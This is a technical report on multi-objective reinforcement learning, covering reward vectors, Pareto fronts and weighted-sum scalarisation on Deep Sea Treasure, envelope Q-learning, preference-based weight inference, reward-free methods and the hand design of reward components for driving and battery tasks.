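# Specified reward vectors in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and what happens without them

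## Vector rewards and the policies learned from them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from states. The return is the total reward over an episode (one run from start to finish), usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor for each step of delay. Training adjusts the policy to maximize its average return.

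Many tasks have more than one goal. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) motivates the field with the example of a dam operator, who has to store water for irrigation and also keep the lake low enough not to flood its shores. According to the guide, engineers usually handle such a task by putting a penalty on floods and a bonus on power output, training the agent, looking at what it does, then changing the numbers and training again. Multi-objective reinforcement learning instead gives the agent a list of rewards at each step, one per objective, and aims to find policies that balance the objectives differently. Nearly all methods assume that a designer or a simulator supplies these rewards and that they are correct.

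### The reward vector and the Pareto front

The formal model is the multi-objective Markov decision process. Hayes and colleagues write it as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, \gamma, \mu, \mathbf{R} \rangle$: the states $S$, the actions $A$, a function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, the discount factor $\gamma$, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, and the reward function $\mathbf{R}$. Only $\mathbf{R}$ differs from the single-objective model. Its output is a vector of $d \geq 2$ numbers, the reward vector. Discounting these vectors and adding them up over an episode gives the vector return,

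$$\mathbf{G} = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t ,$$

with one total per objective. The average of $\mathbf{G}$ over many episodes, $\mathbf{G}^\pi$, describes how well a policy $\pi$ does.

Deep Sea Treasure, the field's standard toy problem, is a useful example because it is small enough to solve by hand. A submarine starts in the top-left corner of a grid and moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. Ten treasures lie on the sea floor, and the more distant ones are worth more. Reaching a treasure ends the episode. The reward vector lists treasure first and time second: $(0, -1)$ for a step through open water and $(v, -1)$ for the step that reaches a treasure of value $v$. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) uses the same rewards but lists time first. Nothing in the game is random, and the submarine can reach only 60 cells, as Cassimon, Eyckerman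 and colleagues note in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (2021), where they argue that the benchmark is too simple to represent practical problems.

With $\gamma = 1$, returns are plain sums. A policy that goes straight to the treasure worth 16, nine steps away, has the vector return $(16, -9)$. One that takes eleven steps to reach it has $(16, -11)$. The direct route dominates the slower one because it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Neither $(16, -9)$ nor $(124, -19)$ dominates the other, since the first takes fewer steps and the second collects more treasure. The vector returns that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front. Here it has ten points, one for the shortest path to each treasure.

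### Weighted sums, and what they miss

Dominance does not pick a winner among those ten. The usual way to pick one is scalarisation, which turns the vector into a single number. In its most common form this is a weighted sum, $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{G}$, where the weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ holds non-negative numbers that sum to one. The popularity of weighted sums has a technical reason. Because

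$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t = \sum_t \gamma^t (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_t),$$

an engineer can collapse the reward vector to one number at every step and run an ordinary single-objective algorithm on the result. Non-linear formulas generally lack this property.

The treasure values differ between publications. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanazawa and Gupta, 2023) gives the two common sets, the original and a later "convex" one. The table lists both sets with the step counts of the usual map. It also gives scores for the original values under three weight vectors (treasure weight first). The best score in each column is in bold.

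| Steps | Original value | Score at (0.5, 0.5) | Score at (0.13, 0.87) | Score at (0.1, 0.9) | Convex value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0 | −0.74 | **−0.8** | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.5 | −2.35 | −2.5 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 3 | −1.0 | −3.96 | −4.2 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 5 | −1.0 | −5.44 | −5.8 | 14.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.0 | −5.92 | −6.4 | 15.1 |
| 9 | 16 | 3.5 | −5.75 | −6.5 | 16.1 |
| 13 | 24 | 5.5 | −8.19 | −9.3 | 19.6 |
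| 14 | 50 | 18.0 | −5.68 | −7.6 | 20.3 |
| 17 | 74 | 28.5 | −5.17 | −7.9 | 22.4 |
| 19 | 124 | **52.5** | **−0.41** | −4.7 | 23.7 |

With the original values, a weighted sum always selects one end of the front. The best policy collects the farthest treasure, worth 124, when the treasure weight $w$ is above 18/141 (about 0.128), and the nearest, worth 1, when it is below. No weight vector selects any of the eight treasures in between. Extra steps raise the weighted sum only if they gain more than $(1-w)/w$ units of treasure per step. Going from the nearest treasure to the farthest gains 123 units for 18 extra steps, or 6.8 per step, while stopping part-way gains at most 4.6 per step (at the treasure of 74). So whenever stopping part-way beats taking the nearest treasure, going to the farthest is better still. The points in between lie below the straight line joining the two ends of the front,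 so no weighted sum is greatest there. The weights also give poor control over the policy. Raising the treasure weight from 0.13 to 1 changes nothing, while lowering it from 0.13 to 0.12 reduces the treasure collected from 124 to 1.

The same thing happens in training. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) includes a test of the Radial Algorithm, which trains a separate policy for each of a set of weight vectors, on the original values: it found the two extremes and nothing between them. Nor is the problem peculiar to a contrived map. *Pareto-depth for Multiple-query Image Retrieval* (2014) cites a theorem on random clouds of points in two dimensions, by which weighted sums miss at least a sixth of the Pareto-optimal points even when the cloud looks convex. (Those are scattered data points and not policies, so the fraction itself doesn't carry over.)

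The convex values remove the sag. Weights of (0.4, 0.6) now select the treasure five steps away, and weights of (0.6, 0.4) select the one seventeen steps away. Nine of the ten treasures are each the single best choice for some weight vector, while the one at fourteen steps only ties with two others at a single setting. With a discount factor of 0.99, all ten are the single best choice for some weight vector. Readers who download the problem should check which version they have, because a method that finds every treasure on the convex map may find only two on the original. The *Deep-Sea-Treasure* environment in MO-Gymnasium, a widely used software library, loads the convex map by default.

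A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains, for every weight vector, at least one policy with the highest weighted sum. It needs two policies on the original map and nine on the convex map without discounting. On the convex map, the treasure at fourteen steps can be left out because it at best ties for the highest weighted sum.

Whether the missing eight matter depends on who will use the policy. If treasure and time both have market prices, a weighted sum is exactly right and those eight are never the best choice. But if the submarine's battery lasts only ten steps, the best treasure it can bring home is the one worth 16, and no choice of weights will train a policy to fetch it.

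Randomising between policies helps only in part. A submarine that heads for the 124 on about 12% of trips and for the 1 on the rest averages 16 units of treasure in 3.2 steps, which is as much treasure as $(16, -9)$ in about a third of the time. Hayes and colleagues note that such mixtures, built from a convex coverage set, are enough for any utility function (a rule that turns a vector return into one number) that increases with every objective, provided that utility depends on the average over many runs. They call this criterion scalarised expected returns. Mixtures are not enough when each run has to be acceptable by itself (expected scalarised returns), because the submarine's battery still runs flat on 12% of trips. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a patient, who would probably object to a doctor choosing medicines at random.

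### Two meanings of "preference"

Many authors call the weight vector a "preference". *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) does so throughout, so a car passenger with a high preference for speed has a weight vector that puts a large number on speed. Others use the word for a judgement that one piece of behaviour is better than another. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) uses it in both senses in a single table of notation. To keep the two separate, this report calls the list of numbers a weight vector and the judgement a comparison.

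Suppose an operator prefers 16 units of treasure in nine steps to 1 unit in one step. If the reward vectors are known and she weighs them linearly, then $16w - 9(1-w) > w - (1-w)$, which only narrows her treasure weight $w$ to values above 8/23, or roughly 0.35. On the original map, every weight in that range sends the submarine to the 124-unit treasure, which she was never asked about. If nobody knows the reward vectors, they also have to be estimated from her comparisons, which is the starting point of learned rewards.

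### Scoring a set of policies

The output of a multi-objective method is usually several policies, and researchers need a number for how good the collection is. Three are common.

Hypervolume is the size of the region that the set dominates, measured from a reference point worse than every point on the front. On the original map, weighted sums find two policies, $(1, -1)$ and $(124, -19)$. With the reference point $(0, -20)$, the near treasure dominates a rectangle 1 wide and 19 high, and the far one dominates a rectangle 124 wide and 1 high. The rectangles overlap in an area of 1, so the hypervolume is $19 + 124 - 1 = 142$. This is 27% of the hypervolume of all ten policies together, which is 535.

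A hypervolume means little without its reference point. When the reference point moves to $(0, -200)$, which Kanazawa and Gupta use, the pair scores 22,462 and the full front 22,855, matching the figure they report for the exact front. The same two policies now get 98% of the full front's hypervolume, even though they miss eight treasures. The Radial Algorithm averages 22,437 in their results, which looks like a near miss to anyone who doesn't know that it found only the two ends of the front.

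Sparsity measures how far apart neighbouring solutions lie, and lower is better. To calculate it, Zhu and colleagues sort the solutions along each objective, square the gaps between neighbours, add up the squares over all objectives and divide by the number of solutions minus one. The pair of extremes scores $123^2 + 18^2 = 15{,}453$, and the full front scores about 438. But a set with only the two nearest treasures scores $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, far better than the full front. Because sparsity doesn't measure how much of the front a set spans, it makes little sense alone, and Zhu and colleagues report it alongside hypervolume.

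Expected utility asks how well the set serves a user whose weights are not known in advance. One draws a weight vector at random, takes the policy in the set with the highest weighted sum, and averages over many draws:

$$EU(\Pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\left[\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{G}^\pi\right].$$

Mu and colleagues train their agent on an average of this kind, with all weight vectors equally likely. On the original map, the two extremes have an expected utility of 53.65, exactly the same as the full set of ten, because the other eight never have the highest weighted sum. This measure therefore doesn't help a researcher who cares about users like the one with the ten-step battery. All three measures are computed from the vector returns, so whoever does the scoring needs a trusted reward vector even if the learner did without one.

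### One policy with a weight input, or many policies

One of two ways to store a range of trade-offs is to keep a set of separate policies, each trained for its own weight vector. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) maintains a population of policies that share a store of past experience, and shifts each policy's weights during training towards promising parts of the front. Such sets can get large. Zhu and colleagues took their reference behaviour from ready-made collections with about 70 policies for a simulated ant and 2,445 for a hopping robot with three objectives. The advantage of a set is that a user can compare the policies' measured vector returns and choose one without specifying any weights.

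The alternative is one neural network that takes the weight vector as an extra input, $\pi(a \mid s, \mathbf{w})$. It is trained on many weight vectors, and the user sets the weights when running it. The user can choose weights that were not used in training, but the network may not generalise to them, so its behaviour there has to be tested.

*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares separate networks with a single network on Minecart, a task in which a cart gathers two kinds of ore and burns fuel. It measures regret, the gap between the best possible weighted return and the one achieved. When the weights jumped to new values every 50,000 steps, the two designs had similar regret late in training, 0.063 for separate networks and 0.068 for the single network, both with a memory that kept varied past episodes. When the weights drifted continually, the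 separate networks had a regret of 0.709 and the single network 0.064, because each separate network needed long training at its own weights and the weights changed too soon. This second result applies to users who change their minds during training, so the first is more relevant to someone who trains first and chooses weights afterwards.

Giving a network the weights as input does not help it reach the concave part of the front. Even a perfect conditioned network, trained on weighted sums over the original map, would have only two behaviours, whatever weights the user chose. Kanazawa and Gupta instead gave their network a random number as input and rewarded it for spreading its returns along the front, without using a weighted sum. It found all ten treasures in every run. However, the user can't tell from the input which policy it will produce, and has to run the policies and look at their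 returns to find out.

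## Where a multi-objective method uses the reward vector

A single network that takes the weight vector as an input needs a training rule that works for all weight vectors at once. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) proposed such a rule, called envelope Q-learning, in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, and Mu and colleagues later built their own method on it. Almost every step of the rule uses the reward vector, and a single weighted number could not replace the vector.

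### Envelope Q-learning, step by step

Ordinary Q-learning, the single-objective algorithm that the multi-objective method builds on, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$.

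In envelope Q-learning the estimate is a vector, $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$. It holds one predicted return per objective, for an agent that acts on the weight vector $\mathbf{w}$. Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ for the episode. Usually take the action with the highest $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$, and sometimes a random one.
2. Store each transition: the state, the action, the reward vector $\mathbf{r}$ and the next state.
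3. Draw a batch of stored transitions and a fresh set $W$ of weight vectors, and pair every transition with every weight vector.
4. Compute a target $\mathbf{y}$ for each pair.
5. Adjust the network so that $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$ moves towards $\mathbf{y}$.

The target in step 4 is

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*,\mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*,\mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a,\;\mathbf{w}'\in W}\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a,\mathbf{w}'),$$

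or just $\mathbf{r}$ if the episode ends there. Yang and colleagues call the maximisation a filter. It searches over actions, as ordinary Q-learning does, and also over weight vectors. For the weights $\mathbf{w}$ that it is currently training, it looks at what the network predicts for an agent acting on any other weights $\mathbf{w}'$ in the set, scores each prediction by $\mathbf{w}$, and copies the best one.

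In an example on the original treasure map, with no discounting, the submarine has just moved one cell through open water, so $\mathbf{r} = (0,-1)$, and the algorithm is training for the weights (0.5, 0.5). For these weights the network has so far found only the treasure worth 16, and from the next cell it predicts $(16,-8)$. For the weights (0.9, 0.1) it has already found the farthest treasure and predicts $(124,-18)$. An older rule, which Yang and colleagues call scalarised, searches over actions only. It uses the prediction for (0.5, 0.5), which scores $8 - 4 = 4$, and sets the target $(16,-9)$. The filter also scores the prediction for (0.9, 0.1) at equal weights, gets $62 - 9 = 53$, and sets the target $(124,-19)$. This lets the algorithm use what it finds under one weight vector when training for all the others.

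This re-scoring needs every component of the reward. Suppose the agent had stored only the weighted reward at equal weights. It would have stored −0.5 both for the step through open water and for a step that gained one unit of treasure and took two units of time. At weights (0.9, 0.1), the first step's reward is −0.1 and the second's is 0.7, but the agent couldn't recover these values from the stored −0.5. It could then use each transition only with equal weights, so step 3, which pairs old transitions with new weights, would be impossible.

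Step 5 combines the error $\lVert\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{Q}\rVert^2$, which compares the vectors component by component, with $|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}|$, which compares only their weighted sums. Training starts with the first error and shifts gradually to the second. Yang and colleagues explain that the first is hard to minimise by itself because the front contains many separate solutions, while the second pulls the network towards better weighted returns. Even the second error requires the algorithm to store the whole reward vector, because it draws $\mathbf{w}$ after storing the transition.

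Yang and colleagues also prove that the exact form of the update converges. They measure the distance between two sets of estimates by the largest gap in weighted value over all states, actions and weight vectors, and show that each update multiplies this distance by at most $\gamma$. The estimates therefore settle on the best achievable weighted return, as measured by $\mathbf{r}$, for every weight vector. The proof does not require $\mathbf{r}$ to match what the designer intended, so with a wrong reward vector the update still converges, but to policies the designer did not want.

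### Keeping policies, moving weights and scoring the result

Methods that train a set of policies use the reward vector in two more places. One is in choosing which policies to keep. Li and Guo (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy for each weight vector in a spread-out set, then compare the policies' vector returns and keep the policies that no other policy dominates. Checking for dominance requires the separate return on each objective, which a weighted sum doesn't preserve.

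The other use of the reward vector is to choose which weights to train next. In LEMUR, Adikari and colleagues shift the weights according to how far the current policies lie from the non-dominated solutions. They use learned rewards, but the calculation is the same as with specified rewards and still requires one number per objective.

The last use of the reward vector is in scoring the agent. Besides the average weighted return, Yang and colleagues use two measures that require the true best returns as well as a reward vector. The coverage ratio measures how well the returns that the agent found match the convex coverage set. It is the harmonic mean of the share of found returns that belong to the set and the share of the set that the agent found. The adaptation error is the average relative gap between the agent's weighted return and the best possible one. Yang and colleagues apply these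 measures only to two problems small enough to have known answers: Deep Sea Treasure with a convex front, and a "fruit tree" in which the agent walks down a binary tree to a leaf that holds amounts of six nutrients. For a restaurant-booking dialogue system and the video game Super Mario Bros., they report the average weighted return.

The filter helped most on tasks with more solutions to find. On Deep Sea Treasure, the coverage ratio was almost the same with the filter (0.994) as with the scalarised update (0.989). On a fruit tree with 64 leaves, it was 0.987 with the filter and 0.914 with the scalarised update. On the Mario game, which has five objectives, the average weighted return was 321 with the filter and 163 with the scalarised update, though the standard deviations over five runs were large (147 and 78).

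All these metrics are calculated from the same reward vector that trained the agent. If one component is wrong, the agent learns to maximise the wrong quantity and is scored well for doing so. A high hypervolume or coverage ratio is therefore evidence about the learning algorithm, but little evidence that the rewards describe the task.

### Why the field takes the rewards as given

The assumption that the reward vector is given suits the problem the field set out to solve. The operator of a dam can measure the lake's level and the power output, but she doesn't know how much weight to give each, and she may change her mind from season to season. Hayes and colleagues accordingly treat the reward function as part of the problem and the user's utility as the unknown. Yang and colleagues describe a setting where the agent doesn't know the relative importance of the objectives, and they list less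 dependence on scalar reward design as an advantage of multi-objective learning. The claim is fair when applied to combining objectives, since the designer no longer has to fix a trade-off before training, but she still has to write each objective as a formula.

Simulators made supplying the reward vector look effortless. In the standard robot tasks, the objectives are quantities such as forward speed, jumping height and energy use, which the physics engine computes anyway. For Mario, Yang and colleagues modified an open-source version of the game to return five numbers, for horizontal progress, time, deaths, coins and defeated enemies. They drew the reward vectors for the fruit tree task at random, so these are correct by definition because they aren't meant to measure anything else.

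Li and Guo also test on a simulated power network with several microgrids (small local grids), where one objective is the benefit that customers get from electricity. The simulator computes this benefit as $w p - \alpha p^2/2$ for a demand $p$, up to a ceiling, with constants $w$ and $\alpha$ that somebody chose beforehand. The learning algorithm receives this number in the same way as it receives a robot's speed, although only the speed is a measurement.

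A third reason is that the field's basic concepts are defined using vector returns. Dominance depends only on the order of the returns, so ranking whole policies separately on each objective would also determine a Pareto front. Hypervolume, sparsity and expected utility depend on the sizes of the differences, which rankings don't provide. Without the reward vector, researchers couldn't compute these metrics, which they usually use to show that a new method beats an old one.

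The assumption is reasonable for a robot's speed or a submarine's travel time, but doubtful for objectives like comfort or safety, where the formula is a guess about what people want.

### Inferring weights over known rewards

A method based on people's comparisons of behaviours may still need specified rewards, although several such methods are promoted as requiring no reward design. Adikari and colleagues, whose own method learns the rewards, point out that some of these methods only infer how one user weighs objectives whose rewards are already known.

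*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) sets out the basic model. A user compares two policies with value vectors $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$ and picks the first if $u(\mathbf{v}_1)+\varepsilon_1 > u(\mathbf{v}_2)+\varepsilon_2$, where $u$ is her utility function and the $\varepsilon$ terms are noise in her judgement. The learner already has the value vectors and has to find out $u$.

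*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) works out a linear version of this in detail. The learner has the full decision process, including the reward vector, but not the user's weights. The user compares two policies at a time and either names the better one or, if their weighted values differ by no more than a small threshold, calls them indistinguishable. The algorithm first computes the best policy for each single objective and has the user compare these, which yields a benchmark policy that the user values reasonably highly. It then selects further policies whose value vectors point in different directions, and uses comparisons to estimate the ratio of each policy's value to the benchmark's for that user. Each ratio gives a linear equation in the unknown weights. With enough equations,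 the learner can solve for the weights and compute the user's best policy.

With two objectives, the method only needs to learn the ratio between the two weights. Suppose two policies have the value vectors $(4,1)$ and $(1,3)$, and a user finds them equally good. Then $4w_1 + w_2 = w_1 + 3w_2$, and since the weights sum to one, they must be (0.4, 0.6). Now suppose the designer made a mistake in the second reward, and the second policy's true value vector is $(1,6)$. The user's answer stays the same, because she judged the policies' behaviour, not their value vectors. But the correct weights are now (0.625, 0.375), so the method gives the larger weight to the wrong objective, and more comparisons of these two policies won't correct this.

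Shao and colleagues show that the number of comparisons needed grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. Because nobody can judge a policy written as a table of probabilities, their second algorithm replaces the policy with a small weighted set of example trajectories that has the same expected vector return. The set contains at most one more trajectory than there are objectives. For example, a traveller might compare a subway ride that always takes an hour with a road route that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise. The set matches the policy only on the objectives in the reward vector, so if the traveller also cares about something else, such as crowding, the examples may give her a false picture of it.

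In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) train one policy for a simulated household robot that sees through a camera and has to find an object or get as far as possible from its starting point. They train it on weighted sums of up to five given rewards, drawing new weights for each episode. They then freeze the policy and estimate only the weights that suit a particular user, which are at most five numbers.

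One source of information about those numbers is comparisons of trajectories. Hwang and colleagues assume that a user with weights $\mathbf{w}$ prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2;\mathbf{w}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(\tau_1)}}{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(\tau_1)}+e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(\tau_2)}},$$

where $\mathbf{r}(\tau)$ is the sum of the reward vectors along the trajectory, and choose the weights that make her answers most likely. (The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning scores into choice probabilities.) For the operator who preferred 16 units of treasure in nine steps to 1 unit in one step, equal weights give her choice a probability of 97%, and weights of (0.3, 0.7) give it only 25%. The fit therefore moves towards a higher treasure weight. In every term, $\mathbf{r}(\tau)$ is a known quantity.

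Users can also steer the robot themselves. The method then looks for the weights under which the frozen policy would most probably have taken the same actions. This calculation contains no reward term, but the given rewards determined how the policy acts at each setting of the weights. Users can also write an instruction, which ChatGPT translates into weights using a description of the objectives and six worked examples. Comparisons worked best of the three options. Hwang and colleagues also tested comparisons between groups of trajectories, with each group produced using one setting of the weights. When people did the judging, this was 17.8% more effective than comparing single pairs.

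The paper's own example shows that weights can't express a preference for something missing from the reward vector. For a robot that has to search a house at midnight without waking a child, the suggested weights are 0 for speed, 0.3 for exploration and 0.7 for safety, because a robot that avoids collisions makes less noise. If the noise came from the robot's motor, no setting of the weights could express a preference for quiet. However many comparisons the user answered, the method would still return the nearest available mixture of speed, exploration and safety.

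Using a weight vector also means assuming that the user's utility is linear. Li and Guo drop that assumption. After an initial round of ordinary multi-objective training, they repeatedly show a decision maker two policies, ask which is better, and fit a flexible function (a Gaussian process) that maps vector returns to utility. They keep the policies with the highest estimated utility and shift new training weights towards the weights of those policies. In experiments with 40 comparisons, their best policy for a simulated humanoid, with forward speed as the favoured objective, ended 2.36 from the target, against 3.80 for PGMORL, which does not use the decision maker's preferences. The two methods performed almost equally well on several easier tasks. Ten comparisons were enough on some tasks but gave clearly worse results on others.

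In these experiments the decision maker always wants one objective above all others, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method finds a compromise. Even if the learned utility is curved, the method can also miss the policy the decision maker would like best, because by default it trains policies on weighted sums. It would miss that policy for the submarine with the ten-step battery.

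Hu, Luo and Li (2026) published a later method under the same title as Li and Guo's preprint. They report that a simulated four-legged robot learned to run like a dog from comparisons alone, and that the method did well against eight others on seven robot tasks and a microgrid problem. In their summary for lay readers, they contrast the method with asking users to design complicated reward functions, but they describe it as replacing numerical weights that users would otherwise set in advance. Li and Guo state explicitly that their kind of method starts from a well-defined problem with several objectives and learns how the user trades them off.

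Yang and colleagues infer weights without asking anyone for them. They give a trained agent a new task that returns only a scalar reward, and search for the weights under which the frozen policy earns the most. After 15 episodes on a fruit tree task where only protein counted, the search put 96% of the weight on protein. It was less successful on Mario, where the largest weight was on the right objective in only three of five single-objective variants after 100 episodes. When only defeated enemies counted, the search gave 0.39 to coins and 0.23 to enemies. Yang and colleagues call the alignment good, which seems too favorable for Mario. Here too, the agent has already learned what coins and enemies are from specified rewards, and the search infers only how much each matters.

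### What "reward-free" training reads

In reward-free reinforcement learning, agents explore an environment without any reward, to prepare for whatever reward function someone supplies later. *Accommodating Picky Customers* (2020) extended some of the theory to several objectives under the name "preference-free exploration". *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) turned a practical reward-free algorithm into a multi-objective one, MORL-FB.

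The underlying idea is that a policy's return depends on two things: how often it visits each state and action, and what the reward is there. A learner that knows the visits can work out the return for any reward function afterwards. The forward-backward algorithm, on which Chen and colleagues build, trains two networks, $\mathbf{F}$ and $\mathbf{B}$. The product $\mathbf{F}(s,a,\mathbf{z})\cdot\mathbf{B}(s',a')$ estimates how much an agent that starts with action $a$ in state $s$ will later visit $(s',a')$, if it follows the policy labelled by the vector $\mathbf{z}$. When somebody supplies a reward function $R$, the algorithm computes the matching label and the value of each action:

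$$\mathbf{z}_R = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{B}(s,a)\,R(s,a)\right], \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbf{F}(s,a,\mathbf{z}_R)\cdot\mathbf{z}_R .$$

The original algorithm draws its labels from a normal distribution during training and does not use the reward until this last step. It can be applied to a multi-objective task by setting $R = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}$, but Chen and colleagues found that this performed poorly. They suspect that random labels rarely resemble those that weighted rewards produce, and that the agent therefore uses its experience to learn behaviour that no user will ask for.

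Both of their main changes reintroduce the reward vector into training. For exploration, they draw a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, take a batch of stored transitions, and compute the label as the average of $\mathbf{B}(s,a)\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r})$ over the batch. They also add a second error term, which compares $\mathbf{F}(s,a,\mathbf{z})\cdot\mathbf{z}$ with the target $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{F}(s',a',\mathbf{z})\cdot\mathbf{z}$, where $a'$ is the policy's next action. This is the scalarised update in different notation. Only the error that trains the two networks to predict visits has no reward term, and its labels still come from recorded rewards.

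Small batches help by making the labels vary. With an exact average, the label would be a fixed matrix times the weight vector, so for two objectives all labels would lie in a plane inside a much larger space. The variation between batches makes the agent practise related tasks outside that plane. All that remains of the reward-free idea is that the agent trains on more reward functions than its users need, in the hope that the extra practice carries over.

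It seems to carry over well. On six robot tasks with up to five objectives, and with three million steps of experience for every method, MORL-FB had the best or nearly the best average weighted return and hypervolume. When Chen and colleagues restricted training to a few weight vectors, one for each objective alone and one with equal weights, MORL-FB's scores fell little, while those of its two strongest competitors fell noticeably. MORL-FB also achieved a higher weighted return than the original forward-backward algorithm for nearly every weight vector on every task. On a simulated ant, removing either of the two changes that use the reward lowered the scores. In these experiments, using more reward information during training improved the method.

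One experiment loosens the assumption a little. Chen and colleagues trained MORL-FB on a hopping robot with two objectives, then ran it without retraining on versions with three and four objectives, which added rewards such as jumping height and vertical speed. They report that the transfer worked, and that it failed with the original algorithm. A designer can therefore add a forgotten objective after training instead of starting again. She still has to write it as a function that gives a number for each stored state and action, because the algorithm uses those numbers to compute the new label.

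## Writing the reward vector by hand and testing it

When a task comes without rewards, the designer has to write the reward vector herself. She lists the objectives, finds a signal for each, sets the signal's scale and timing, and tests the result. Splitting the reward into components means she doesn't have to decide in advance how to weigh the objectives against each other, but she still has to specify each component correctly.

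### From a list of goals to a list of numbers

The list of objectives can get long. For driving, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone and everything outside the car. Training ignores any objective the designer leaves out. Objectives can also overlap. Penalties for collisions and for repair costs both include damage to the car, so a reward with both counts that damage twice.

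Knox and colleagues repeat a textbook rule that reward signals should measure the desired outcomes and leave the agent to find out how to reach them. Outcomes such as a safe arrival come only at the end of a drive, which makes learning slow, so designers often break this rule by adding rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving. This is called reward shaping. The added rewards can backfire. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

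Potential-based shaping is one safe way to shape a reward. The designer picks a function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, such as minus the distance to the destination, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward at each step. Over an endless run the added terms cancel, apart from $-\Phi(s_0)$ for the starting state. Every policy that starts from the same states therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The designer still has to write the true reward separately because she needs it to score the agent.

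Even an obvious reward signal can fail to reflect what designers prefer. Knox and colleagues try measuring progress as the share of the route that the car has covered. A car that always stops exactly halfway would then average 0.5, and so would one that completes half of its trips and never starts the rest, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second car. Obeying the law is even harder to express as a number, because the penalties include fines, lost time and prison. The researchers consider measuring passengers' experience through surveys, which are intrusive and biased, or by whether people use the service again.

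The balance between rewards also depends on their scale and on the length of a time step. Suppose a car earns up to 1 per step for speed and loses 1 for a collision. Halving the time step doubles the number of steps in each trip, so the total reward for speed doubles while the collision penalty stays the same. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. For the other nine, they had to write to the researchers to get these details.

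A reward vector helps when circumstances change. In an example from Knox and colleagues, if fuel prices rise, the operator can increase the weight on fuel costs instead of designing a new reward. But changing the weights can't fix a bad component. The car that always stops halfway and the one that cancels half its trips have the same average progress and cover the same average distance, so their fuel costs are about equal too. With only those two objectives, no weight vector favours the better car. Adikari and colleagues point out more generally that multi-objective methods have the same reward-design problem as ordinary reinforcement learning, but for each objective.

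### A battery and a highway

Mu and colleagues wrote two reward vectors for simulated tasks that they offer as evidence of practical potential. In the battery task, an agent runs an energy store for up to 50 steps. At each step it sees the stored energy, the renewable energy coming in, the demand and the market price, and it decides how much to charge or discharge. The reward vector is

$$\mathbf{r} = \left(-\,\text{price} \times \text{energy bought},\;\; -1 \text{ if the battery discharges, otherwise } 0\right).$$

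An electricity meter can measure the first component. The second is a proxy for battery wear, on the reasoning that fewer discharges make the battery last longer.

Suppose demand is 12 kWh, renewables supply 5 kWh and the price is 0.20 per kWh. Buying the missing 7 kWh gives the reward vector $(-1.40, 0)$, and taking it from the battery gives $(0, -1)$. Taking 1 kWh from the battery and buying the other 6 gives $(-1.20, -1)$, with the same wear penalty as discharging all 7. The error grows over several steps. An agent that discharges 5 kWh in each of ten steps receives a total wear penalty of 10, while one that discharges 50 kWh in a single step receives a penalty of 1, even though fast discharging is generally harder on a battery. Charging incurs no wear penalty at any speed.

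The cost component is much better, but it also depends on a decision about timing. Two runs with the same electricity bill get the same score even if one ends with a full battery and the other with an empty one. A designer could fix this by crediting the energy left at the end. The wear component is harder to fix because the outcome that matters, lost capacity, builds up over months or years, so a designer who needs a number at every step has to use a proxy.

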